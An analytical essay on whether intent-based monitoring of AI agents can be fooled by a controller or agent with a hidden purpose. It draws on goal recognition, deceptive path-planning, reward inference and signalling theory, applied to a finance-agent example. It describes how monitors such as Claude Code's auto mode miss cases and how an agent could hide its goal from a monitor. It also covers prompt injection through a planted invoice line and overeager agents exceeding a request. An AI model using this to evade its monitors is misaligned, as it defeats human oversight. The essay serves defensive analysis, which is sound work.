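# Whether an adversary can evade intent-based monitoring of AI agents by shaping behavioural signals

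## What intent-based monitoring observes and decides

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. It may read files, query a database, send messages or make payments, often without a human reviewing each step. Intent-based monitoring means watching how an agent acts to judge whether its purpose is legitimate. Intent-based access control grants, narrows or withdraws the agent's permissions according to what it appears to be trying to do.

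The approach is new. Gartner, a technology research firm, first listed intent-based access control in its yearly review of digital identity in 2026. It rated the technology embryonic, with less than 1% market penetration, according to *AI agent intent, explained* by the security vendor Silverfort. Much of the writing on the subject comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. The harder question is whether the approach works when somebody deliberately makes an agent's behaviour look legitimate while using the agent for something else.

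### How an agent gets access

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes, from a request in everyday language. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares clicking a button with forwarding an email thread and a short instruction. The click leaves a clear record of what the user wanted, but the email doesn't, so the agent has to interpret how much it may do.

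The language model acts on the outside world only through tool calls, which are requests to a piece of software to do something such as read a file or send a message. The surrounding program runs each call and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next call. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one task.

An agent usually needs a credential for a call to succeed. The better kind is a short-lived token issued under OAuth, a widely used authorization standard. The token limits what its holder may do and can identify the agent separately from the person it works for. Many deployments fall short of this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, and agents carrying permanent keys that anyone who obtains them can use. When an agent logs in with a person's password,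 the service identifies it as that person.

The service must then decide whether to permit the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) states that "the model proposes" and the system must still authorize. The two dominant methods are role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a role such as "accounts clerk", and attribute-based access control, which bases the decision on properties of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the department or the time of day.

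Neither method records why a permitted action is happening. The running example from here on is a finance agent that a company allows to read ledgers and send summaries by email. Its controller, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, has described the task as a weekly cash summary for the finance director. The controller may also want the supplier prices in those ledgers for another purpose, perhaps to pass to a competitor. The role permits the agent to read the ledgers and send a summary in either case. An attribute rule helps only if someone foresaw the attribute that differs, such as an outside recipient.

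Apelblat, in *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, makes the same point about cloud systems, where two agents can call the same interfaces for different business purposes. He runs a company that sells such controls, but the observation is sound. Other examples in this literature are weaker evidence for monitoring intent than they seem. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* describes a scheduling agent that books a meeting and, because someone has slipped an extra instruction into its input, also sends the company's customer contacts to an outside address. Every action fell within the agent's permissions. A permission limited to the calendar for that one task, which is the remedy Auth0 builds, would have stopped the export without anyone judging intent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a related failure in which a user approves sending one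 summary to one person and the system turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The hard cases for intent are those that well-written permissions would not prevent.

### The three questions

Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, gives the clearest short statement of what intent-based access control is meant to do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the article on its website on 14 July 2026, but it is one practitioner's argument and not an Alliance standard. It opens with an unnamed retailer whose automation agent had legitimate access to transaction records and a staging ledger. The agent combined the two permissions in a way nobody had foreseen, and the result drew regulatory scrutiny even though nobody had stolen a credential or broken a rule. The mechanism is plausible, but the anecdote has too little detail to check.

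When an agent asks to do something, say query a sensitive database, Banerjee would have the access system ask:

- What task has the agent declared, and can the system verify that declaration cryptographically?
- Do the agent's actions so far in the session match the behaviour expected for that task?
- Does the permission it wants fit within the minimum scope that the task needs?

In his design, the agent carries a certificate that names its current task and expires within minutes. If the agent's behaviour drifts from that task, the system revokes its access.

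Each question has a gap that matters when the adversary is deliberate. A cryptographic signature proves who made a declaration and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the declaration is true. The finance agent's controller can sign "weekly cash summary" while intending something else.

Expected behaviour usually comes from earlier runs or from someone's idea of the task. If the controller has been collecting supplier prices since the first week, expected behaviour based on earlier runs will include collecting them.

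The minimum scope for a task depends on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang write the condition for a plan π as A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent currently holds. Several plans may reach the same goal with different permissions. For example, an agent can prepare a cash summary from account totals or from every invoice line, and whoever chooses the second route can truthfully say that the plan needs every invoice line. Asking whether a plan needs a permission is therefore a weaker test than asking whether a less intrusive plan would do.

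### Declared, inferred and hidden purposes

Proponents also disagree about whose intent the system should consult. Gartner's definition refers to the "captured or inferred intent of users interacting with an agent" (quoted in Silverfort's *Our 3 takeaways from the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Digital Identity*). Silverfort's own product reads the agent builder's instructions. Microsoft's *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) ranks four layers of intent, with the organisation's policies first, followed by the agent's assigned role, the developer's design and the user's request.

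For the question of evasion, it is more useful to distinguish declared, inferred and hidden purposes. A declared purpose is the task that an agent or its controller states before or during a session. An inferred purpose is the one a monitor attributes to the agent from its behaviour. A hidden purpose is an aim that the agent or its controller pursues but conceals from the monitor. Silverfort acknowledges that a declared purpose is "declared, not verified". There is also no settled standard form for stating one, and in a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

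Inferring intent is also difficult, even when everyone is honest. Auth0 points out that "schedule a meeting" might cover only a calendar entry, or also a room booking and a message to the team. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model makes the inference from the user's prompt and the tool's description. It labels the tool as direct (it does what the user asked), prerequisite (a necessary step towards that), supporting (useful but inessential) or misaligned (irrelevant). For the finance agent, reading account balances would be a prerequisite. Reading supplier prices could plausibly pass as supporting, which is a broad category.

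Monitors draw these inferences from behavioural signals, meaning anything an observer can record about how the agent acts.

| Behavioural signal | Example from the finance agent |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their contents | It queries the payables ledger for every supplier |
| Order of calls | It opens supplier contracts before it looks at any cash balance |
| Timing | It runs at two in the morning, three days before the summary is due |
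| Data touched | It reads single invoices where totals would do |
| Destination of output | It emails an address outside the finance department |
| Mouse and typing patterns | It fills in a web form faster than a person could type |
| Written reasons | It notes that it needs supplier detail to reconcile the totals |

Giving a monitor more signals can make it worse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own prose so that it could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and they removed tool results because they can contain hostile instructions. Putting both back made the reviewer worse at catching actions that overstepped the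 user's request. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The drawback of the chosen design is that the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a file or job or made it up.

### What the monitor can do about it

A monitor that controls access has four basic responses: allow the call, deny it, ask a human, or revoke the agent's access altogether.

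Auto mode uses all of them in some form. It allows file reads and searches without consulting the reviewing model because they change nothing. That is reasonable for coding, but in the finance example the harm starts with reading. When the reviewer denies a call, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

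Asking a human for permission is a limited safeguard because people who approve nearly every prompt soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless.

Revocation is instead limited by timing. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access can block future reads but cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient. If the monitor flags the finance agent only after the summary has gone out, the recipient already has the supplier prices.

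The harm from misjudging intent depends largely on whether the judgement can add permissions or only remove them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that infers what the user wants, then permits only the part that fixed policy already allows. If such a monitor misreads the agent's purpose, the company is no worse off than with the fixed policy alone. Misreadings can do more harm if the company loosens the fixed policy because it trusts the monitor.

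### Four adversaries

How easily someone can fool the monitor depends on who is trying, because different adversaries control different signals.

A controller with a hidden purpose has the most control over the signals that monitoring observes. The controller writes the declared purpose, instructs the agent, chooses when it runs, and can split the work across sessions so that no single trajectory looks odd. The agent may sincerely believe that it is preparing a cash summary, in which case its written reasons will be honest but will not reveal the controller's purpose. The controller cannot easily change records that somebody else keeps, such as the ledger system's log of which rows it returned. But even those records may not help, because if the controller is entitled to receive the summary, the misuse can begin after delivery, and the session will then produce the same signals as an honest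 one.

Someone may also misuse an agent that belongs to another party. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, gives the example of a customer service agent, which must not let a user's wishes determine what that user may do. In the finance example, a manager could ask for salary figures under the pretext of a budget review. Such a user shapes the request, which in turn influences the agent's tool calls and reasons, but does not set the agent's standing instructions or permissions. Copty and colleagues' ranking suits this case well because it puts the user's request last. A monitor that judges legitimacy by the user's messages, as auto mode largely does, offers less protection here.

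An outsider attacks through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, a supplier might hide a line in an invoice telling the finance agent to forward the ledger. The outsider can then influence everything the agent does, including the reasons it writes, but not the declared purpose or the user's request. The monitor can therefore compare the agent's actions with a standard the attacker hasn't altered, so intent-based monitoring is most likely to work in this case. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a planted instruction and tries to post secret settings to an outside address. The reviewer never sees the instruction, but doesn't need to, because the user didn't ask for anything like that.

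Finally, the agent may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Anthropic distinguishes a model with its own goals from an overeager agent, which goes further than the user would approve, and from an agent that makes an honest mistake about what its action will affect. The last two cases are more ordinary and involve no hidden purpose, and the retailer's ledger agent seems to fit here. An agent that did hide an aim could choose its tool calls, their order and timing, and its written reasons. It could not rewrite the task its controller had declared, unless the system lets agents declare their own tasks, as Banerjee assumes in the first question.

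### Measuring a monitor's errors

Three measures recur in tests of monitors. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 sessions of finance agents, and 20 of them serve a hidden purpose. If it flags 18 of the 20, its detection rate (also called recall) is 90%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate sessions, its false positive rate is 5%. Only 18 of its 67 flags are then correct, so its precision is about 27%. If only 2 of the 1,000 sessions served a hidden purpose, the same rates would produce about 2 correct flags and 50 false ones.

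Many monitors give each case a score, and someone picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more illegitimate cases but also more legitimate ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a random illegitimate case scores higher than a random legitimate one. Suppose two illegitimate sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The illegitimate session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rates that a busy company would accept.

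Auto mode shows this trade-off in a working system. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged the intent, treating something the user had said as consent to the action.

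In a later, larger study, Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the permission prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). That is a strong result against careless approval, but the commands were clearly dangerous as written, whereas the finance agent's controller would need only ordinary actions such as a ledger query and an email.

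## When actions reveal a goal and when they do not

A ledger query or an email gives a monitor evidence about an agent's purpose only if honest and dishonest agents make such calls at different rates. Researchers in automated planning study how to infer an agent's goal from its actions, which they call goal recognition.

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, define the goal recognition problem by a model of the available actions and their effects, the starting state, a list of candidate goals, and the observed sequence of actions. The observer picks a goal from the list or gives each one a probability. By definition, the list contains the true goal. That is harmless in a puzzle with twenty possible solutions, but a monitor's designers have to guess in advance what a dishonest controller might want. If the list for the finance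 agent's monitor contains only a cash summary and a tax return, the monitor will divide all the probability between those two, however strange the agent's behaviour becomes.

### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to update an estimate. For a goal G and observed actions O:

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these actions from an agent with that goal. The constant α makes the probabilities of all the goals sum to one. When there are only two candidate goals, odds are easier to work with. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the actions are under one goal than the other.

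Suppose that one in 1,000 of the finance agent's runs serves a hidden purpose, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The agent reads the ledgers in every run, legitimate or not, so seeing it do so gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a hidden purpose stays at 0.1%. Now suppose that the agent uploads a file to an outside address, which happens in half of hidden-purpose runs but only one in 1,000 legitimate runs. The upload is 500 times as likely in a hidden-purpose run as in a legitimate one, so the odds become 500 to 999 and the probability rises to about one third.

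Now suppose that the company also sends files to its bank and auditors, so that 20% of legitimate runs include an upload. Hidden-purpose runs still upload 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and the same upload raises the probability only to about 0.25%. The upload has lost most of its value as evidence because honest agents now upload more often, even though the adversary's behaviour has not changed.

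Weak signals can add up if they are independent. Eight of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 60%. But eight weekly uploads are not independent if one standing instruction causes them all.

The ratio is also hard to estimate. A company can count uploads in its ordinary runs, but it will have few confirmed cases of hidden purposes, and those are only the cases that somebody caught.

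### Estimating likelihoods from the cost of a plan

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to estimate likelihoods without past cases. They assume that an agent usually takes an efficient route to its goal. The observer can then ask how much of a detour the agent's actions would be for a particular goal.

For each candidate goal, a planning program finds two plans. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred, with cost c(G, O). The other is the cheapest plan that does not, with cost c(G, not-O). The cost difference is:

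Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not-O)

The likelihood follows from:

P(O | G) / P(not-O | G) = exp(−β · Δ(G, O))

Here β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. A large positive difference is evidence against the goal. If every plan for the goal includes the observed actions, the difference is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1.

Their example is an agent walking across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations, labelled A to F. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. After six steps, a route to A that includes those steps has a length of about 11.2, compared with 8.1 for one that doesn't, a difference of 3.2. For C the difference is 0.8. With equal priors and β set to 1, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A. The agent was heading for E, which stood out only at step 11.

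The same calculation works for tool calls, where it puts a number on whether a less intrusive plan would do. Suppose the finance agent can prepare a cash summary with four calls if it uses account totals, or seven if it uses individual invoice lines, and the monitor sees it read the invoice lines. Under the declared purpose, the agent has chosen a plan with three more calls than necessary, which has a likelihood of about 0.05 when β is 1. An agent that must also collect supplier prices cannot avoid the invoice lines, so under that purpose the likelihood is 1. The ratio of about 21 raises a 0.1% prior on the second purpose to about 2%.

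The number depends on what the monitor knows about the agent's alternatives. If the account totals are unreliable that week, even an honest agent needs the invoice lines. Both likelihoods are then 1, so reading the lines doesn't help the monitor tell the two goals apart.

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, including one adapted from intrusion detection with 15 candidate goals. They hid a goal, generated a plan for it and showed the observer a sample of the actions. With an exact planner, the hidden goal was among the top-ranked goals in every problem once the observer saw at least half of the actions. In the intrusion problems, a tenth of the actions was enough, although an average of 1.8 goals then tied for first place.

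These results are good, but the problem was easier than the monitor's. All the goals had equal priors, so the hidden goal in an intrusion problem had a prior probability of 1 in 15 rather than 1 in 1,000, and nobody was trying to mislead the observer. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, calls this keyhole recognition, where the agent does not know that anyone is watching, or does not care. He distinguishes it from intended recognition, where the agent helps the observer, and obstructed recognition, where the agent works against the observer. Intent-based monitoring of a dishonest controller is obstructed recognition, but Pereira's methods cover only the keyhole case.

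Speed is another obstacle. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) proves that computing the cost-difference solution exactly is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. In Ramírez and Geffner's block-stacking problems, the exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem, and a much rougher planner took 53 seconds but often missed the hidden goal. Modern hardware would shorten these times, but a monitor that approves each tool call has seconds at most.

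Pereira and colleagues avoid most of this work by using landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. A program extracts the landmarks for each goal once, then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has reached. One version gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. In that version, a message to a competitor would count for a great deal if the agent itself sends it, while opening the ledger would count for very little because it is a landmark for almost anything a finance agent might do.

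### Language models as goal recognisers

Monitors such as Claude Code's auto mode and MetaPermit rely on a language model's judgement rather than a planner. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models infer goals in standard planning problems, with no examples or extra training. Each model received the rules of the domain, the candidate goals and the observed actions, then scored every goal. An answer counted as correct if the true goal received the highest score, alone or tied.

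| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

The 67% for GPT-OSS-20B overstates its ability, because with so little evidence the model named nearly five goals per problem on average. GPT-4o's results are more worrying because it did no better when it saw the whole plan than when it saw a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and hardly used the evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when they ran the tests, did use the evidence but struggled as plans grew longer. In the domain with the longest plans, it found the true goal in only 54% of problems even when it saw every action.

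Later models may well do better. But a model that starts from plausibility and barely updates would be poor at monitoring an agent whose controller has a plausible story. Long trajectories are also normal for AI agents. The models' written explanations would not reliably reveal this problem. In this test, the models wrote them after giving their scores, as justifications, and some contained invented details.

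### How long a purpose can stay hidden

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, study how long an agent can hide its destination from an observer. Their observer uses a simplified form of the cost-difference method to recalculate the probability of every candidate goal at each step. A step is truthful if the real goal is more probable than any other, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a path, after which the real goal remains the most probable until the agent arrives.

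This limits concealment because the agent has to arrive somewhere. As it nears the real goal, the cost of finishing the journey falls towards zero. The cost of reaching a different goal generally does not, so the observer's estimate eventually tips. For a start s, a real goal r and another goal g, Masters and Sardina show that the tipping distance from r is:

½ · [d(r, g) + d(s, r) − d(s, g)]

Here d is the length of the shortest route between two points. If there are several other goals, the smallest result across them applies. Once the agent is closer to its real goal than this distance, every step is truthful, whatever route it took to get there. For example, if two goals are each 10 steps from the start and 6 steps from each other, the distance is 3, and the agent cannot disguise its destination once it is less than 3 steps away.

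A deceptive agent can keep its goal ambiguous without taking detours that might expose it earlier, because the most efficient paths to two different goals can overlap for much of their length.

The limit disappears when both purposes need the same actions. The distance between the two goals is then zero and the other two terms cancel, so the estimate never has to shift to the real goal. The formula also gives zero when the real goal lies on the shortest route to the innocent one. The finance agent could be in either position. Its actions are the same for both purposes if the misuse begins only after delivery. If the summary requires invoice lines, an agent that wants supplier prices gets them partway through the honest task.

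According to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), if two hypotheses produce the same observations but call for different responses, any procedure based only on those observations has a worst-case error of at least one half, even if it collects more observations of the same kind. Because the procedure cannot tell the hypotheses apart, it gives each response with the same probability under both. Its chances of being right under the two hypotheses therefore add up to at most one, so the smaller of them is at most one half.

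A monitor can have high average accuracy despite this failure. If 1 in 1,000 sessions has a hidden purpose, a monitor that labels every session legitimate is right 99.9% of the time but misses every hidden purpose.

Even where a tipping point exists, it may not come until the supplier prices are leaving the company. Masters and Sardina also assume that all the goals start out equally likely. If the hidden purpose instead has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the evidence must favour it by more than 999 to 1 before it becomes the more likely one, which delays recognition further.

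They also assume a naive observer, meaning one who does not expect deception, but acknowledge that someone who watches the same agent repeatedly might adapt. Adapting would help a monitor against an agent whose concealment leaves a pattern, but not against one whose sessions match honest ones exactly.

### Changing the environment so that goals separate earlier

A company usually chooses which tools and data agents can use, though it cannot choose their controllers' purposes. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) proposed altering the environment so that any agent acting in it reveals its goal as early as possible.

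They measure success by worst-case distinctiveness, the greatest cost an agent can incur while its observed actions still fit more than one goal. When every action costs 1, this is a number of steps. Lower values are better for the observer, and 0 means the first action reveals the goal.

*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019) describes an airport hall where passengers enter at one point and walk to domestic gates on one side or international gates on the other. A passenger taking a shortest route can walk four steps straight ahead before turning and revealing which gates they are heading for, so worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without making anyone's shortest route longer.

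The benefit depends on the assumptions. If passengers may stray from a shortest route by up to two steps, the measure rises to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and it takes three barriers to reach 0. Gaps in sensor coverage also reduce the benefit. If no sensor covers the first cell beside the entrance, a passenger can take one step without revealing anything, even with the barrier in place.

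For the finance agent, the equivalent of a barrier would be to replace the tool that returns the whole ledger with two tools, one for account totals and one for invoice lines. If the weekly summary needs only totals, an honest agent can still write it without the invoice tool, and a call to that tool distinguishes an agent pursuing another goal from one that is only preparing the summary. The company could withhold the invoice tool, as least-privilege rules would recommend. But if some tasks need invoice lines, keeping the tool available and logging its use gives the monitor a much more informative signal than a query to the whole ledger.

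Keren and colleagues assume that being watched does not affect how agents behave. Their bound is the worst case over every permitted plan, so it should also hold for an agent that deliberately hides its goal but keeps to those plans. It fails if the agent will accept longer detours than the designers allowed for. Masters and Sardina object that redesigning the environment can make deliberate deception easier, because when early steps point clearly to one goal, an agent can give a false impression sooner. Early actions in a redesigned environment are therefore good evidence of an agent's goal, but less so when the agent takes the monitor into account.

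How easily a goal can be recognised also depends on who designs the environment. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats keeping a goal private as another legitimate objective and uses the same general approach to keep goals indistinguishable for longer. If the finance agent's controller also builds its tools, the company cannot assume that those tools will help it tell honest use from dishonest use.

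### Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent wants

These methods all assume that agents pursue their goals reasonably well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They write about human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose competence is unknown.

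They describe an agent by two components. The reward function R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, bias and error. The result is a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer can see the policy but wants to know the reward function.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy completely, so the difficulty of inferring the reward function doesn't come from a shortage of data.

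Their paper argues that an observer cannot identify an agent's goal just by preferring the simplest explanation, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. The agent may have no preferences and just behave as it does. It may value exactly the actions it takes, or it may hate those actions and always act against its preferences. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a reversed version (−p, −R), in which the agent has the opposite preferences and acts against them. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple.

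Some parts of this argument are less well established than others. The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. That length depends on the programming language, so the results that rely on it hold only for languages that are reasonable by the paper's standards. The claim that a sensible account of human preferences is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. I find no such weakness in the basic result, which is enough to rule out reading a purpose directly from a log.

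A finance agent that reads every invoice line may want supplier prices and plan well, or want only a cash summary and plan wastefully. Both explanations fit the same log, and overeager agents are common enough that the innocent one is often true. This ambiguity is harder to dismiss than the possibility that the agent is trying to avoid cash summaries and failing, which no company would conclude.

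Constraints can look like preferences too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of transport. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices between pairs of options are not enough to distinguish what people value from what they noticed or would pick by default. If the ledger tool returns supplier prices by default, every agent that uses it will seem interested in them.

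Some ambiguity remains even when the agent plans perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, however rich the data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the family of equivalent rewards, which in slightly different notation is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

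Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the weight on the future, and h can be any function that assigns a number to each state. While conditions stay the same, the same actions are best under all these rewards, so a monitor can mostly ignore the differences between them. Once the environment changes, the best actions may differ from one reward to another. An agent's clean record is therefore weaker evidence after the company gives the agent new tools.

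### Assumptions that restore the inference

The inference becomes possible again if the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions, a condition that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes explicit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much this knowledge matters. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the agent ranks the other actions. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, the observer can bound the error in the inferred rewards. Ramírez and Geffner's formula rests on a similar assumption about the costs of plans.

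A company can test whether an honest agent acts efficiently by setting tasks whose purpose it knows, running the agent many times and measuring how often it takes unnecessary steps. The results don't apply to a controller who is hiding something, because that controller may prefer a plan that looks innocent to a more efficient one. The monitor would then be wrong about which plans the controller prefers, and the important question would be how much extra effort it takes to look innocent.

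Another remedy is to assume either the goal or the beliefs and infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server's goal is to win the game, which makes it possible to infer what servers believe about their chances. A monitor cannot use this method because the agent's goal is in doubt.

Varying the environment is more promising. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that narrow down the possible rewards. The company could add a reliable source of account totals and see whether the finance agent still reads invoice lines. If it does, the need for totals is no longer a good explanation, though habit or a badly written instruction might be. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing an agent in more environments need not help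 when its rationality is unknown.

People still judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions. A company may adopt some of its own, but some are less reliable than others against an adversary. The assumption that controllers generally mean what they declare is reasonable for most staff but false in exactly the cases the monitor is meant to catch. A rule that an agent must not read invoice lines when totals would do is safer, because the company can enforce it without deciding whether the controller was dishonest or the agent was clumsy.

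## What it costs to look legitimate, and how much can be hidden

A dishonest controller may need no effort to look innocent, or may need more than the access is worth. Economists have studied the same problem in hiring, where an employer has to judge an applicant's ability from things the applicant can partly control.

### Signals that only honest parties can afford

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) divides what an employer can observe about applicants into indices, such as age, which they cannot change, and signals, such as education, which they can. A signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to acquire. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

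His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half, and does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, the education would cost the first group more than the extra wage of 1 and the second group less. Only the second group gets educated, so the employer can identify every worker correctly. Raising y* within that range adds no information and costs the second group more.

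The same arithmetic applies to access. Suppose access to the ledgers is worth 50 to both an honest controller and a dishonest one, and the company asks for a signal that costs the honest one 10 and the dishonest one 80. The honest controller would gain 40 by sending it and the dishonest one would lose 30, so the company can rely on the signal. But if access were worth 100 to the dishonest controller, he would gain 20 by sending the signal, and the company could no longer rely on it. A check that is adequate for routine accounts may therefore be inadequate for merger plans, which may be worth more to a dishonest controller.

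Both controllers can declare "weekly cash summary" as their purpose without effort or penalty, so the declaration doesn't help the company tell them apart. A penalty for lying can change this. If the penalty is 1,000 and the company has a 10% chance of discovering a false declaration, a controller who lies loses 100 on average, while one who tells the truth loses nothing. But the company then needs some way to discover the lie, which is what the monitor was supposed to provide.

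Good behaviour may be no better as a signal. Someone who wasn't doing the work would struggle to fake a year of punctual, accurate cash summaries, but a controller who also wants supplier prices still does the work. The ledger system's log is not an index (a sign that can't be manipulated) either, because the controller chooses the behaviour it records. A more useful signal would be the controller's willingness to accept a tool that returns only account totals, because the tool would deny a dishonest controller the supplier prices but only inconvenience an honest one.

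Bacharach and Gambetta (2001) applied signalling theory to trust. They describe a mimic as someone who deliberately displays signs of a trustworthy quality they lack. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, summarises their "secondary problem of trust": anyone who relies on signs of trustworthiness must also decide whether to trust the signs. This problem applies to intent monitoring in every session.

A signal can also work if it costs everyone the same but honest parties gain more from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, compare people who expect a long relationship with people who would rather cheat once and leave. A signal of cost c separates them if:

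R / (1 − δ) − P > c > T − P

R is the payoff from each honest round, δ is the long-term party's chance of another round, T is the payoff from cheating once, and P is the payoff without trust. If R is 10, δ is 0.9, T is 50 and P is 0, a signal that costs between 50 and 100 is worth sending for the long-term party but not for someone who plans to cheat once. A lengthy security review could be such a signal, since a supplier hoping for years of business has more to gain from completing it than someone planning a single theft. It would not stop a controller who plans to take a little every week for years, because that controller also values a long relationship.

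Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their model in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Letting people send a costly signal did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They attribute this to the many short-term players who honoured trust anyway. A company whose controllers are nearly all honest should expect something similar, and most of the burden of proving good faith would fall on people who meant no harm.

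### How common mimicry becomes

Mimicry also depends on how hard the other side looks for it. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models this as a game similar to bluffing in poker, with examples that include minors using fake driving licences and taxpayers misreporting their income. Potential mimics decide whether to try, and their target decides whether to pay for an investigation. Investigating is worthwhile only if the share of mimics among those who look legitimate exceeds:

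β* = d / [l · (1 − p)]

Here d is the cost of an investigation, l is the loss from missing a mimic, and p is the chance that a mimic passes the investigation. If reviewing a session costs $20, missing a mimic costs $10,000, and reviewers miss half of the mimics they examine, β* is 0.4%, or one session in 250.

If mimicry is more common than this, the company investigates more, which makes mimicry less attractive; if it is rarer, the company investigates less. When the company investigates only some sessions, the share of mimics settles at β*, however much they want the access. A tenfold increase in the loss from a missed case would reduce that share to one session in 2,500, so mimicry can be rare even where the stakes are high.

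That encouraging result holds only if investigations work reasonably well. If disguised sessions look the same as honest ones, p is 1, no investigation is worthwhile, and everyone who would gain from mimicry attempts it. Fearon also assumes that investigators never accuse an honest person, which is untrue of any monitor with false positives. Penalties matter too, and an outsider who plants instructions in an invoice may have little to lose.

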